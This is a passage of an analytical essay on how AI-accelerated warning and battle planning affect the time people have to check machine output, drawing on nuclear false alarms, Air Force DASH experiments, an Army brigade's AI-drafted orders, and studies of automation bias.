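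In both cases the error arose between the sensors and the screens. Faster fusion would have shown the officers a false attack sooner. Access to the sensor readings, which the fault had not affected, helped them. An AI system that combines everything into one picture may make those readings harder to see unless its designers give people a separate way to view them.

In September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. It had shown only five missiles, and he expected a real first strike to be far larger. Ground radars didn't confirm the attack either. Besides checking the warning, Petrov challenged it by asking whether such an attack made sense. Horowitz worries that an officer with too much confidence in an AI system would be less likely to do that.

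In 1995, Russian radar operators picked up a research rocket that scientists had launched from Norway. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, and Russian leaders watched the rocket's path for several minutes until they could see that it wasn't heading for Russia. Better software might have recognised the path a little earlier, but they would still have had to wait for the rocket to fly far enough to show where it was going.

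Chambers and colleagues find this history reassuring. They write that people recognised every past false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons, and that countermeasures and procedures have both improved since. They consider it extremely unlikely that the United States would launch a massive strike when there was no threat. They see a greater danger that leaders already at war will misread a real event, for instance by mistaking the aim of an enemy's limited nuclear strike.

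It is reassuring that none of the four alarms ended in a launch, but four cases can't support much confidence by themselves. Even if every such alarm had a 50 per cent chance of ending in a launch, all four would end without one about 6 per cent of the time. Errors can also occur after a decision. Blair says he knows of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly relayed a practice launch order as a real one.

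### Putting people in the president's place

Watch officers train for alarms, but a president might face one without having practised. Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation, the Nuclear Biscuit, to study how people decide in that position. A participant takes the oath as president, learns of an incoming strike and has minutes to decide whether to retaliate before the strike destroys the American ICBMs. Between September and December 2021, they collected data on Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

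Riles writes in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, the page for an interview with Weiner, that two-thirds of the participants chose to launch, even after warnings that the information was uncertain or the alarm might be false. Kütt had earlier told the *Guardian*, in a report that appears in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, that most people so far had picked an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond". That is hard to reconcile with a third of participants holding back. Both accounts are for a general audience, but Weiner and Kütt (2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*) deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a research archive, with a release date of December 2025, so other researchers can check the count.

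The two conclude in their summary for a seminar at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security that the results cast doubt on the assumption that a president would respond to an incoming strike as rationally as American policy expects. But the participants were students and officials in headsets, not presidents, and these accounts don't compare people who had more time with people who had less. The experiment gives reason to doubt that seven or eight minutes ensure restraint, but it can't show whether nine or fifteen would.

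Sometimes a change in the briefing may help more than extra time. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a separate survey experiment in which Weiner told some people explicitly that they could choose not to launch. More of them declined than when every option was a way to strike. She infers that some people wanted to refuse but didn't think to ask for an option they hadn't been offered. She wants every presidential briefing to present that option as prominently as the others, which would take seconds and require no AI.

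Some of the same biases also affect nuclear choices when no missile is incoming. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which even people opposed to nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as projected US troop deaths rose. More time to decide won't necessarily remove such a bias.

### Earlier warning and its risks

Congress asked for the study by Chambers and colleagues in its defence law for 2019. The House of Representatives had wanted a study of reducing the role of launch under attack, but a compromise with the Senate changed the subject to how to give presidents more time. The team interviewed 33 experts, then tried out its ideas in a workshop and two table-top exercises. The team warns that many of its conclusions are subjective. The options fall into four groups. The last column of the table is again an inference.

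| Aim | Options the study assessed | Could faster processing help? |
|---|---|---|
| Gain time | Earlier signs of an enemy's preparations; better sensors; quicker assessment after a strike; clearer displays for the president | Yes |
| Use time better | A crisis handbook; simpler conference procedures; training for advisers; reliable connections | A little |
| Reduce the need for a quick decision | Forces and command links that can survive an attack; non-nuclear ways to strike | Hardly |
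| Give up quick use | No prompt nuclear launch in some or all circumstances | No |

Detecting signs of an attack before launch could give leaders far more time than processing data faster afterward. If intelligence showed an enemy preparing its missiles six hours before launch, leaders could start to consult and draw up options long before the first satellite alarm. AI might help find such signs in large amounts of data. But these signs are much more ambiguous than a rocket plume, and leaders who react to them may change the situation they are trying to understand.

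Dennis Phua describes this problem in his commentary for RSIS. When China held exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, governments could see the ships and aircraft, but the movements could have been a political signal, coercion or preparation for war. Phua argues that faster warning may leave leaders less time to test such explanations before they act. If leaders move forces as a precaution, the opponent may respond, and leaders then have to interpret that response as well as the original event.

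His questions about visibility and reversibility help distinguish the precautions a government might take. An opponent can't see the president's advisers being connected to a conference line, and staff can end the call at any time. But an opponent may see more missile submarines going to sea. Chambers and colleagues note that such a deployment would make American forces harder to destroy and so reduce the pressure to launch quickly. The precautions that give a president the most extra time can therefore also be the ones that most alarm an opponent.

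This difficulty existed before AI. During the 1979 alarm, American interceptors took off, and in 1980 bomber crews started their engines, before anyone knew the warnings were false. Crews could reverse these steps, but Soviet observers might have noticed them. A system that gives the alarm two minutes earlier also gives crews two more minutes to take visible steps, unless commanders delay those steps until someone has checked the warning.

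### Changing the deadline

The flight time of a Russian missile limits how long an American ICBM is safe in its silo, but the United States can still retaliate after the missiles land. In Blair's timeline, submarines begin to launch between minutes 35 and 40, after the first Russian warheads have exploded, and bombers based in the United States begin to attack only after eight to twelve hours. So minute 17 is the deadline only for a president who wants to use the ICBMs before they are destroyed.

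A president prepared to lose the silo missiles could wait to see whether warheads exploded, and would then know whether the attack was real. To retaliate after that, someone with authority to give the order has to survive, along with a communications link to the submarines. Amoroso and colleagues treat nuclear warning as a case of inherent scarcity, and they are right about the silo missiles. But whether a president feels bound by the silos' deadline depends on decisions governments made years earlier about forces, plans and communications.

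Chambers and colleagues agree with much of this. They judge American submarines on patrol to be highly survivable, and say that administrations of both parties have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning. If a small attack threatened some ICBMs, hundreds of others would remain, so there would be little reason to hurry. Leaders would face strong pressure to act quickly only in a massive attack that seemed likely to disarm the country, which they think extremely improbable. To make such pressure even less likely, they recommend prioritizing forces and command links that can survive an attack. Their other main recommendations are to prepare senior advisers better and to improve warning before an attack and assessment after one.

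They still advise against giving up the ability to launch promptly, because an enemy who knows that the ICBMs might leave before its warheads arrive can be less confident of a successful first strike. They also point to the risk of failing to act in time, an error that critics of launch on warning tend to mention less. A president with too little confidence in the evidence might hold back from striking an enemy's missiles, which the enemy might then fire.

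Processing two minutes faster would hardly affect this disagreement. It depends on how much the threat of a prompt launch adds to deterrence when the submarines would survive anyway, and on how likely a launch on false warning is. Nobody has good data on either. If the submarines and the command links are as robust as the study says, the case for waiting out an attack looks strong to anyone who doubts that the added threat deters much. If the links are fragile, a president may feel pressure to act early even with a perfect warning system, and spending money on the links would relieve that pressure more than spending it on quicker analysis.

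### Promises of human control

According to Horowitz, France, China, the United Kingdom and the United States have said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over nuclear weapons.

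In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, describe the agreement with China as a valuable first step and overall progress as modest. They say the Pentagon is giving lower priority to putting AI into nuclear operations for now. It is still working on uses such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems, but is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The two minutes in the example above are therefore a guess about systems that may come later.

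Other nuclear powers may not follow the same rule. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the Soviet Union already built a system to automate part of a launch decision, and that weaker states that are losing ground may find automation attractive. The Soviet system, Perimeter, was meant for use if an attack silenced the leadership. According to Horowitz, most accounts say that if it detected a nuclear attack, it would notify the general staff and, if nobody answered, transfer launch authority to local commanders. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

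A leader who trusted such a system might feel less need to launch on warning, because retaliation would remain possible after the leader's death. The system would make that possible by removing people from the decision, which the American and Chinese statements are supposed to prevent. The American statement also covers the people who inform the president, so it should keep officers like Petrov in the warning centres. But it sets no minimum for how long they or the president have, so it would be satisfied whether the president had nine minutes to decide or two.

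## Faster options and the work of checking them

A president facing a missile alarm would choose among strike options that planners wrote long before, but most military staffs have to draw up their options after something has happened. AI can make that work much faster. At the levee, it cut the time needed to generate options from six minutes to one. In US Air Force experiments, software has produced options within seconds when people needed 15 minutes. Someone then has to check which options would work.

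### How software draws up options

*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Deb Henley's Air Force account of one experiment, describes three programs that run one after another. The first recommends actions against a target. The second ranks the weapons or other means best suited to each action. The third turns these pairings of action and means into courses of action. It starts with the top-ranked pairing, adds the support it needs, such as refuelling aircraft or surveillance, and then does the same for the next.

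The number of options grows quickly because choices multiply. If a staff can choose among five aircraft, four weapons, five routes and three kinds of support, there are 5 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 300 combinations. In a fraction of a second, a computer can list them and reject any that need more fuel than the aircraft carries. Adding ten possible take-off times raises the total to 3,000, but checking them takes the computer hardly any longer.

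Software can judge an option this quickly only if the relevant facts are in its data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a target that requires four cruise missiles that only qualified pilots may fire. The software finds two aircraft that can carry two missiles each, and two pilots who are free to fly. Unless its data include the pilots' qualifications, someone has to ask the squadron. Other questions, such as how much danger to the crew a target justifies, require a commander's judgement. People read no faster when a machine has written the plan, and they may take longer to check it than a plan of their own because they don't already know its assumptions.

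### What DASH-2 measured

In July 2025, the Air Force ran DASH-2, the second of its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming. Six companies and a military team had two weeks to build software for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The software had to find the best available weapon to destroy an already identified target. Developers first watched crews work without it, and the final runs compared crews with and without it.

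The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that machines gave recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The software was about as accurate as people, although the account gives no error rate for either.

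Two officers give very different figures for the gain in speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, told DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that recommendations came 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude said that people took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from his figures that AI was 400 times faster per option. The two officers' figures may cover different tasks, or only one may include the time people spent using the software.

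Claude also said that some of the machines' plans weren't completely viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. A battle manager can spot an absurd plan at a glance, but needs time and expertise to notice that one sensor in a sensible-looking plan won't work through cloud.

### Five hours of review for each problem

Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. Assuming a battle manager spent one minute on each solution, reviewing the options for a single problem would take five hours. Reviewing everything one vendor's software produced in that hour would take 100 hours.

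One battle manager told DefenseScoop that the process took about ten minutes without AI. Even if the software did it instantly, the ten minutes saved would be enough to check only ten of the 300 options.

A reviewer can usually find a valid option without checking all 300. About 70 per cent of one vendor's recommendations were valid, so a reviewer picking at random from that vendor's list would need 1.4 checks on average to find one valid option and 4.3 to find three. Finding the best option takes much more work because it could be anywhere on the list.

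A long list of options from one source also protects less against error than it appears to, because a single fault can make many of them invalid. According to the Department of War, changing one algorithm would have raised that vendor's share of valid options from 70 to more than 90 per cent. One fault therefore accounted for at least two-thirds of its invalid options. If options failed independently, three chosen at random would all be invalid less than 3 per cent of the time. If the same fault always affected all three, that could happen up to 30 per cent of the time. However, a reviewer who finds the fault can reject every option it affects at once.

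### Better options in DASH-3

People would have much less to check if nearly all the options were good. In DASH-3 in September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators worked on complete courses of action for problems including planning an air strike and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best machine's options were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their options met that standard. Ohlund said the AI systems could produce such plans in under a minute.

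On these figures, a reviewer would need just over one check on average to find a workable machine option and about two to find a workable human one. AI would then save time on checking options as well as generating them.

The Air Force itself judged which options were viable, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The published accounts don't name the judges, give their criteria, or explain whether the judges knew which plans came from machines. They compare the best of several tools, at 97 per cent, with people in general, at 48 per cent, and leave out how the other tools did. They also leave out how many options the judges scored. A score of 97 per cent could mean one bad plan in 33 or 30 in 1,000, and the smaller sample would be much weaker evidence.

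Ohlund listed other reasons for caution in an interview with Breaking Defense. The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training, using unfamiliar data. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The people and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people often forgot or misremembered it under pressure.

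Before the clock started, the company with the best tool had standardised all the data and translated the written parts into a form its software could use, so the time of under a minute excludes this work. In a real crisis, a staff could prepare data about its own missiles in advance, but it would have to enter news about the enemy as it arrived.

The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so organisers announced storms and airfield closures themselves. DASH-3 was therefore a weak test of the kind of mistake Claude described in the DASH-2 plans. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant AI output. But one operator described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions" that people could build on, and finishing such plans also takes time.

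Drawing up courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that units can carry out. If all 13 steps took equally long, eliminating that one would shorten the process by less than 8 per cent.

### What a ranked list leaves out

Software can reduce the review work by filtering and ranking the options before anyone sees them. It removes options that break a fixed rule, such as a fuel limit, then scores the rest against the commander's aims and shows the best few. In DASH-2, the software often gave reasons for its ranking, and one battle manager said this made operators more confident.

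Ohlund described a more extensive version in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. With a "human on the loop", the computer makes all the recommendations, sorts them and puts them in order, and the person "will then just make some final decisions". At a minute each, reviewing five options takes five minutes instead of the five hours needed for all 300, but the person no longer sees the other 295.

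Suppose software lists 300 ways to lower the river and shows the engineers the best five. An outdated record lists the sluice gate as out of service, so the software has removed every option that uses it. All five options it shows involve blowing up the levee. The engineers can check each of them carefully, find no mistake, and still destroy the levee when they could have opened the gate and shut it again.

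If they looked at ten of the hidden options, chosen at random, they would have only a 3.4 per cent chance of seeing one particular good option. But if a faulty rule had wrongly removed a fifth of the hidden options, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one of those. Random checks are therefore better at revealing a bad rule than at recovering a single good idea. Checking a short list of the rules the software applied, with the number of options each removed, would be quicker still. An engineer who knew that the gate had been repaired could spot the mistake in seconds.

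People filter options too, often without noticing. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a particular reconnaissance aircraft. During DASH-2 he realised that a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. Software can suggest options people would have missed, so its ranked list may be better than one they would have made alone. Filtering is most dangerous when many teams use the same filter, because a fault in it hides the same options from all of them.

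A ranking also depends on the question its designers started with. Software that ranks ways to destroy a target won't list leaving it alone as an option unless its designers add it. This matters because, in Weiner's survey experiment on nuclear decisions, more people declined to launch when they were told explicitly that they could decline.

### More tasks in the same hour

Henley's first account covers a larger experiment in May 2026, which combined tools from the three DASH events of 2025. One captain said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task. With the tool, they completed five or six in that time, or about one every ten minutes. By his account, the team used the time saved to complete more tasks. They had also had a week to practise, so the tool may not explain the whole improvement. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*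 (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that the data analysis was still under way.

The Air Force has probably collected better evidence. Its researchers recorded operators' performance and workload in DASH-2. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that software logged how each run progressed, with and without AI, in a further DASH in July 2026. The public accounts don't break down the minutes spent on checking, challenge or deliberation, so they can't show whether operators used any of the saved time to examine the options more carefully.

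### A brigade that kept the planning for people

One Army staff used AI mainly to write up plans that people had made. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, three captains describe a training exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, with their brigade of the 101st Airborne Division. The staff produced three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each. The Army's planning rule gives a headquarters one-third of the available time and leaves two-thirds to the units below it. A headquarters that takes 23 hours therefore needs at least 69 hours in total to follow the rule, which leaves its battalions at least 46 hours to prepare.

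The staff first used AI to pick out tasks, limits and deadlines from the orders they had received, and sent their battalions a warning order within an hour. The plans officer, the commander and the operations officer then worked out the courses of action themselves at a map. Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the plans officer talked through the plan for twenty minutes while software transcribed the talk. Thirty minutes later, another AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order in the Army's format.

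This division of work preserves much of the understanding that planners gain by making a plan, which Stewart and Hinds fear AI will remove. It also makes checking easier, because officers can compare the draft with a plan they already know. A battle manager choosing from 300 machine-made options has no such plan to compare them with.

The brigade's executive officer also asked an AI tool for critical questions about the plan and took them to the meeting where the staff coordinated it. One question was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. Questions need less checking than plans because a bad question wastes a minute of a meeting, while an unnoticed error in an order can get soldiers killed.

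The AI still made serious mistakes in the drafts. It gave units the wrong designations, reversed the map lines that units use to coordinate their advance, and invented names for control measures that didn't exist. Some travel-time estimates were off by thirty to sixty minutes. The captains warn that any of these mistakes could have led soldiers to fire on their own side or miss a rendezvous. They credit the section chiefs, who treated AI output as unverified, with catching the mistakes. They don't report how many mistakes there were, how long the checks took or whether anyone looked for mistakes the chiefs had missed.

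The captains claim that AI gave the commander and staff time to understand the problem, picture the fight, weigh risks and decide. This is the clearest claim in the military planning sources here that people used saved time to think. But the captains were describing their own work, and they had no control group. They say the pace was significantly faster than most brigades manage in such exercises, but give no times for comparable staffs or for their own staff without AI. They also don't break down the 23 hours, so it's unclear how much thinking time AI added. The battalions' 46 hours were valuable only if they used them well, and the captains don't report whether they did.

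The captains say that a brigade that adopts AI without assigning named people to validate each type of document is worse off than one without AI. They also point out that their tools ran on unclassified networks with a good connection, which a staff at war may not have.

### Shortening a three-day cycle

Air forces usually take much longer than a day to plan one day's strikes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco divide the American 72-hour air tasking cycle into stages and estimate what AI could do for each.

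| Stage | Hours before the flying day | Expected help from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Setting objectives | 72–60 | Not examined |
| Choosing and ranking targets | 60–36 | Shared, current data in place of separate spreadsheets and slides |
| Matching weapons to targets and allocating aircraft | 48–18 | Faster access to data; largely automatic schedules |
| Writing and sending the orders | 18–12 | Nearly automatic drafts for people to review |

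The four stages last 12, 24, 30 and 6 hours. Two of them overlap by 12 hours, so the stages cover 60 hours in total, not 72. The orders go out 12 hours before flying begins.

AI could help most clearly with allocating aircraft. Delivery companies already use algorithms to decide which vehicle delivers each package, and the Air Force has a similar problem with aircraft and weapons. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could produce a schedule in minutes. With review and revision, the work might take a few hours instead of the 12 to 18 it takes now. They expect experienced people to keep matching weapons to targets and planning individual missions.

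These estimates are for a system that doesn't yet exist. It would need current information on aircraft, crews and ammunition that individual units now keep in their own files. Shared data could also prevent some errors. For example, a planner with an old copy of the target list may not know that a building has moved to the no-strike list.

In the parallel case of supplying ammunition to artillery units, the two say staffs could use the saved time either to respond faster or to review plans and explore alternatives. Faster preparation can also let people decide later, with newer information. In the air tasking cycle, for example, planners now close the target list 36 hours before the flying day. If allocation took three hours instead of fifteen, and nothing else held them up, they could close it at 24 hours. Aircraft would fly at the same time, but planners would have twelve more hours to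 learn that a target had moved or that civilians had entered a building.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that commanders who see software move information quickly may underestimate how long people need to make difficult judgements, and cut both the time and the staff for them. Officers may also stop cross-checking information because they assume the system has already done it. The two argue that speeding up a process rarely improves operations much unless commanders also change who decides and who validates the results.

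### More alternatives and faster decisions

Having more options doesn't always slow people down. In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, Eisenhardt (1989) studied how eight microcomputer companies made major decisions, such as whether to develop a new product or form an alliance. Her research group interviewed every member of each top management team and reconstructed the decisions from their accounts. The group timed each decision from the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting, to the commitment to act.

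Of the eight companies Eisenhardt studied, four took between one and a half and four months to make their decisions, and the other four took between six and eighteen. The ten decisions she timed averaged 2.4 months in the fast group and 12 in the slow one. The fast teams considered more alternatives than the slow ones and often used more information, especially current information about their operations and competitors. They also relied on experienced advisers and had ways of resolving disagreements. Eisenhardt links making fast decisions in this way to better company performance.

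Her finding is evidence against the idea that people must limit their options to decide quickly. Comparing several alternatives may make the strengths of each clearer. But eight companies are a small sample, and well-run teams may have been better both at finding alternatives and at deciding quickly. Shepherd (2020) notes that the few studies of strategic decision speed have conflicting results, and leaves open whether speed helps or harms the quality of decisions.

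The executives in Eisenhardt's study also had months to examine a small number of alternatives. Her finding gives some reason to hope that a battle manager who gets ten good options from software instead of three can decide both quickly and carefully. It gives much less reason to expect this when the software lists 300 options and the battle manager has ten minutes to read them.

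## What people do with the time when they check AI advice

A battle manager who has ten minutes to check a machine's options can spend them looking for mistakes or glance at the top option and approve it. Researchers have studied this choice in experiments by timing people as they decide whether to follow an AI's advice, often making some of the advice wrong on purpose. Participants often accept bad advice even when they have time to notice the mistake.

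Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite signs that it is wrong. Experimenters usually measure it as overreliance, which is how often people match the AI's answer when it is wrong. This measure also counts people who would have made the same mistake alone, so it is most informative when a comparison group works without AI.

### Anchoring on the advice

One explanation for automation bias is anchoring. People start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little, because adjusting takes effort and they stop once an answer seems plausible. Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe this with a formula. For someone who starts at even odds, a simplified version in log-odds is

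log-odds of an answer = evidence from the case + β × evidence from the AI's advice

Someone who gives the advice the right weight has a β of 1, and someone anchored to it has a higher β.

Suppose an AI is right four times in five, so its advice favours breaching the levee by 4 to 1, or 1.39 in log-odds. After looking at the river herself, the engineer puts the odds at 5 to 1 against breaching it, or −1.61. If she gives the advice a weight β of 1, the total is −0.22 and she rejects the advice, but with a β of 1.5 the total is +0.47 and she breaches the levee.

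If she spends another minute looking at the river and her odds against a breach rise to 10 to 1, she will reject the advice even with a β of 1.5. If she spends that minute rereading the AI's reasons, her evidence stays the same and she still accepts. Extra time therefore helps against anchoring when she uses it to gather evidence the AI's answer didn't already contain. Her evidence helps only if it doesn't share the AI's faults.

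### Making people wait

Rastogi and colleagues tested whether more time weakens anchoring. They recruited 47 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to predict whether students would pass a class. After practising on 15 students, participants judged 36 more, this time seeing a simple statistical model's prediction for each. The researchers said the model was 85 per cent accurate. They chose eight cases that participants should have known enough to get right and reversed the model's correct predictions. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case and could not move on early.

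Participants rejected the reversed predictions 48 per cent of the time when they had ten seconds and 67 per cent when they had twenty-five. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect runs from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per extra second, so fifteen more seconds could raise the rejection rate by as little as 1.5 points or as much as 27.

In the other 28 cases, participants disagreed with about one prediction in ten, however long they had. The published accuracy figures imply that seven of the 28 predictions were also wrong, so even if every disagreement was justified, participants rejected fewer than half of the wrong ones. Rastogi and colleagues think that people knew no more than the model in these cases, so extra time didn't help them correct it.

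When time is limited, it makes sense to spend it where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Rastogi and colleagues used their result to design a rule that gives people more time for cases in which the AI is less confident. Suppose the AI is wrong in 40 of 100 cases, and people know enough to spot the errors. Based on the experiment's figures, spending fifteen more seconds on each case, or 25 minutes in total, would catch about eight more errors. If the AI were wrong in only 10 of the 100, the same 25 minutes would catch about two more.

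The rule works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. In *Beyond Recommendations*, a study of airline pilots, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) warn that models can be wrong with high confidence. An AI that misreads the units of a river gauge might still report high confidence, and the rule would then give the engineer the least time when she needs it most. They also note that enforced waits can make people engage more with the advice, but that users dislike the waits.

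### Asking for an answer first

Another remedy is to make people answer before they see the advice, so they start from their own view. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested this with logic puzzles in which people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60 per cent of cases, a workable but worse one in 20 per cent and a wrong one in the rest.

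In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw no timers, while others saw a clock for the whole session and a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, which they could overrun. Choosing a workable but worse medicine earned half a point for accuracy.

| Timers and advice | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers, no AI | 0.66 | 86 | – |
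| No timers, advice shown at once | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| No timers, advice after a first answer | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Timers, no AI | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Timers, advice shown at once | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Timers, advice after a first answer | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without timers, having to answer before seeing the AI's advice made no significant difference to accuracy, time or overreliance. With timers, people who had to answer first took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and followed bad advice less often. They were not significantly more accurate overall, possibly because they also became less willing to accept good advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which making people answer first or delaying the advice made them less likely to accept recommendations, whether correct or not.

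At these speeds, people under time pressure would solve about 29 puzzles in twenty minutes if they saw the advice at once, and about 22 if they had to answer first. Showing the advice at once is therefore better if the only goal is to get as many right answers as possible. But if an error is as bad as 1,000 minutes of delay, as in the earlier levee calculations, the extra 14 seconds per puzzle would be worthwhile even if answering first lowered the chance of error by only 0.02 percentage points. An experiment of this size can't reliably detect a difference of two points, let alone one a hundred times smaller. So its finding of no significant difference is little help in deciding whether to require a first answer before an irreversible step.

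Answering before seeing the AI's advice may help mainly the people who rely on AI most. Among participants who got a random mix of advice types, these people were 55 per cent accurate on hard puzzles under time pressure when they saw the advice at once, and 70 per cent accurate when they answered first. People who relied on the AI less were about as accurate either way, and answering first took them longer. Overreliance in the first ten minutes also predicted overreliance in the next ten, so software could identify which users to slow down. This analysis was exploratory and should be repeated before an organisation bases a rule on it.

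Having people answer before they see the AI's advice doesn't always take longer. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the same two orders for people reading X-rays, and Swaroop and colleagues report that the time spent didn't differ. Users still tend to dislike the extra step. Mastrianni and colleagues cite studies in which people in clinical and other settings found systems less useful if they delayed advice or forced users to answer first.

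### Time to reconsider

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied the time people had before and after seeing an AI's advice. Lay participants solved spatial problems or estimated numbers of objects. They gave a first answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. Shortening the time before the first answer had no consistent effect on how much they relied on the AI. Giving them more time after the suggestion made them more likely to follow it.

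Rastogi and colleagues found that more time made people less likely to follow wrong advice, which seems to conflict with Cao and colleagues' result. Anchoring can explain both results, as Mastrianni and colleagues suggest. Participants needed time to move away from the answer they started with, which was the AI's in Rastogi's study and their own in Cao's. For someone who has already answered, more time to reconsider is useful if the AI is right, but it may also make them more likely to accept wrong advice.

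People can also keep working fast after a deadline is removed. In the smaller of Swaroop's experiments, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without timers. Once they had worked with timers, they kept up much the same pace without them. In the blocks without timers, people who saw the advice immediately averaged 48 seconds per puzzle, compared with 76 seconds for people in the larger experiment who never saw a timer. Comparing two experiments is only a rough guide, but it suggests that when a manager withdraws a self-imposed deadline, people may not start checking carefully again straight away.

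People under time pressure may rely more on AI advice without noticing. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants assessed tissue samples and made 560 estimates with AI advice, half of them under time pressure. Their average reliance on the advice, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. Their confidence was almost the same, at 3.65 and 3.63 out of 5. The increase in reliance is small and may not appear in other experiments.

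### Doctors who decided before the advice arrived

Mastrianni and colleagues studied 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other clinicians who are used to working quickly. The participants listened to 12 simulated cases based on injured children and decided whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The spoken reports lasted 91 seconds on average, and participants had 30 seconds after each to finish. They had no AI in three cases, a display that summarised the findings in three, and the same display with recommendations in six. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

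With recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as without AI, and participants took no longer. The summary alone didn't significantly improve accuracy. Participants may have taken no longer partly because they often missed the advice. The recommendations appeared only at the end of the spoken report, and in 134 of 408 decisions the participant had already answered and moved on.

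Many others used the advice to check an answer they had already given. Participants replaced a wrong answer with a right one fifteen times after seeing a correct recommendation, and switched to a wrong answer only twice after seeing an incorrect one. One doctor said that disagreeing with the AI was useful even when the AI was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". A surgeon found such disagreements "discomfiting". Twelve participants ignored the recommendations altogether.

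The benefit may be smaller than it looks. In cases with recommendations, answers that people chose before the end of the report and kept were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for equally early answers without AI, even though those people hadn't yet seen a recommendation when they chose. Part of the gap may arise because people later replaced some wrong early answers, which removed those answers from this group, and some of it may be chance.

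If recommendations appeared earlier, more doctors would see them before deciding, but the AI would have less information about the patient and might be wrong more often. Earlier recommendations would also remove the first answer that doctors in this experiment gave voluntarily.

### Pilots with time to spare

Zhang and colleagues compared recommendations with software meant to support pilots' own reasoning. They gave 32 professional pilots three flight-simulator scenarios in which they had to choose another airport. Eight pilots received recommendations when the problem began. Another eight got no recommendations but saw warnings throughout the flight about conditions at nearby airports, such as wet runways. A third group of eight had both, and the last eight had only a table of airport information.

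In one situation, the airport in Hamburg closed about an hour before landing. The software recommended Hanover, which looked suitable, but didn't account for the many other aircraft that would be going there too. The researchers had told the pilots that the software considered only what was in the table. Six of the eight pilots who had only recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight who had only the table. Four did so with continuous warnings and three with both, but the groups were too small to show whether those results differed from the result with the table alone.

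The pilots were under no time pressure in this situation, and decision times didn't differ significantly between the groups. Most of those with recommendations still made the mistake. Some pilots avoided it by saying they would ask air traffic control how busy Hanover was. A short call would give them information they couldn't find by studying the table longer.

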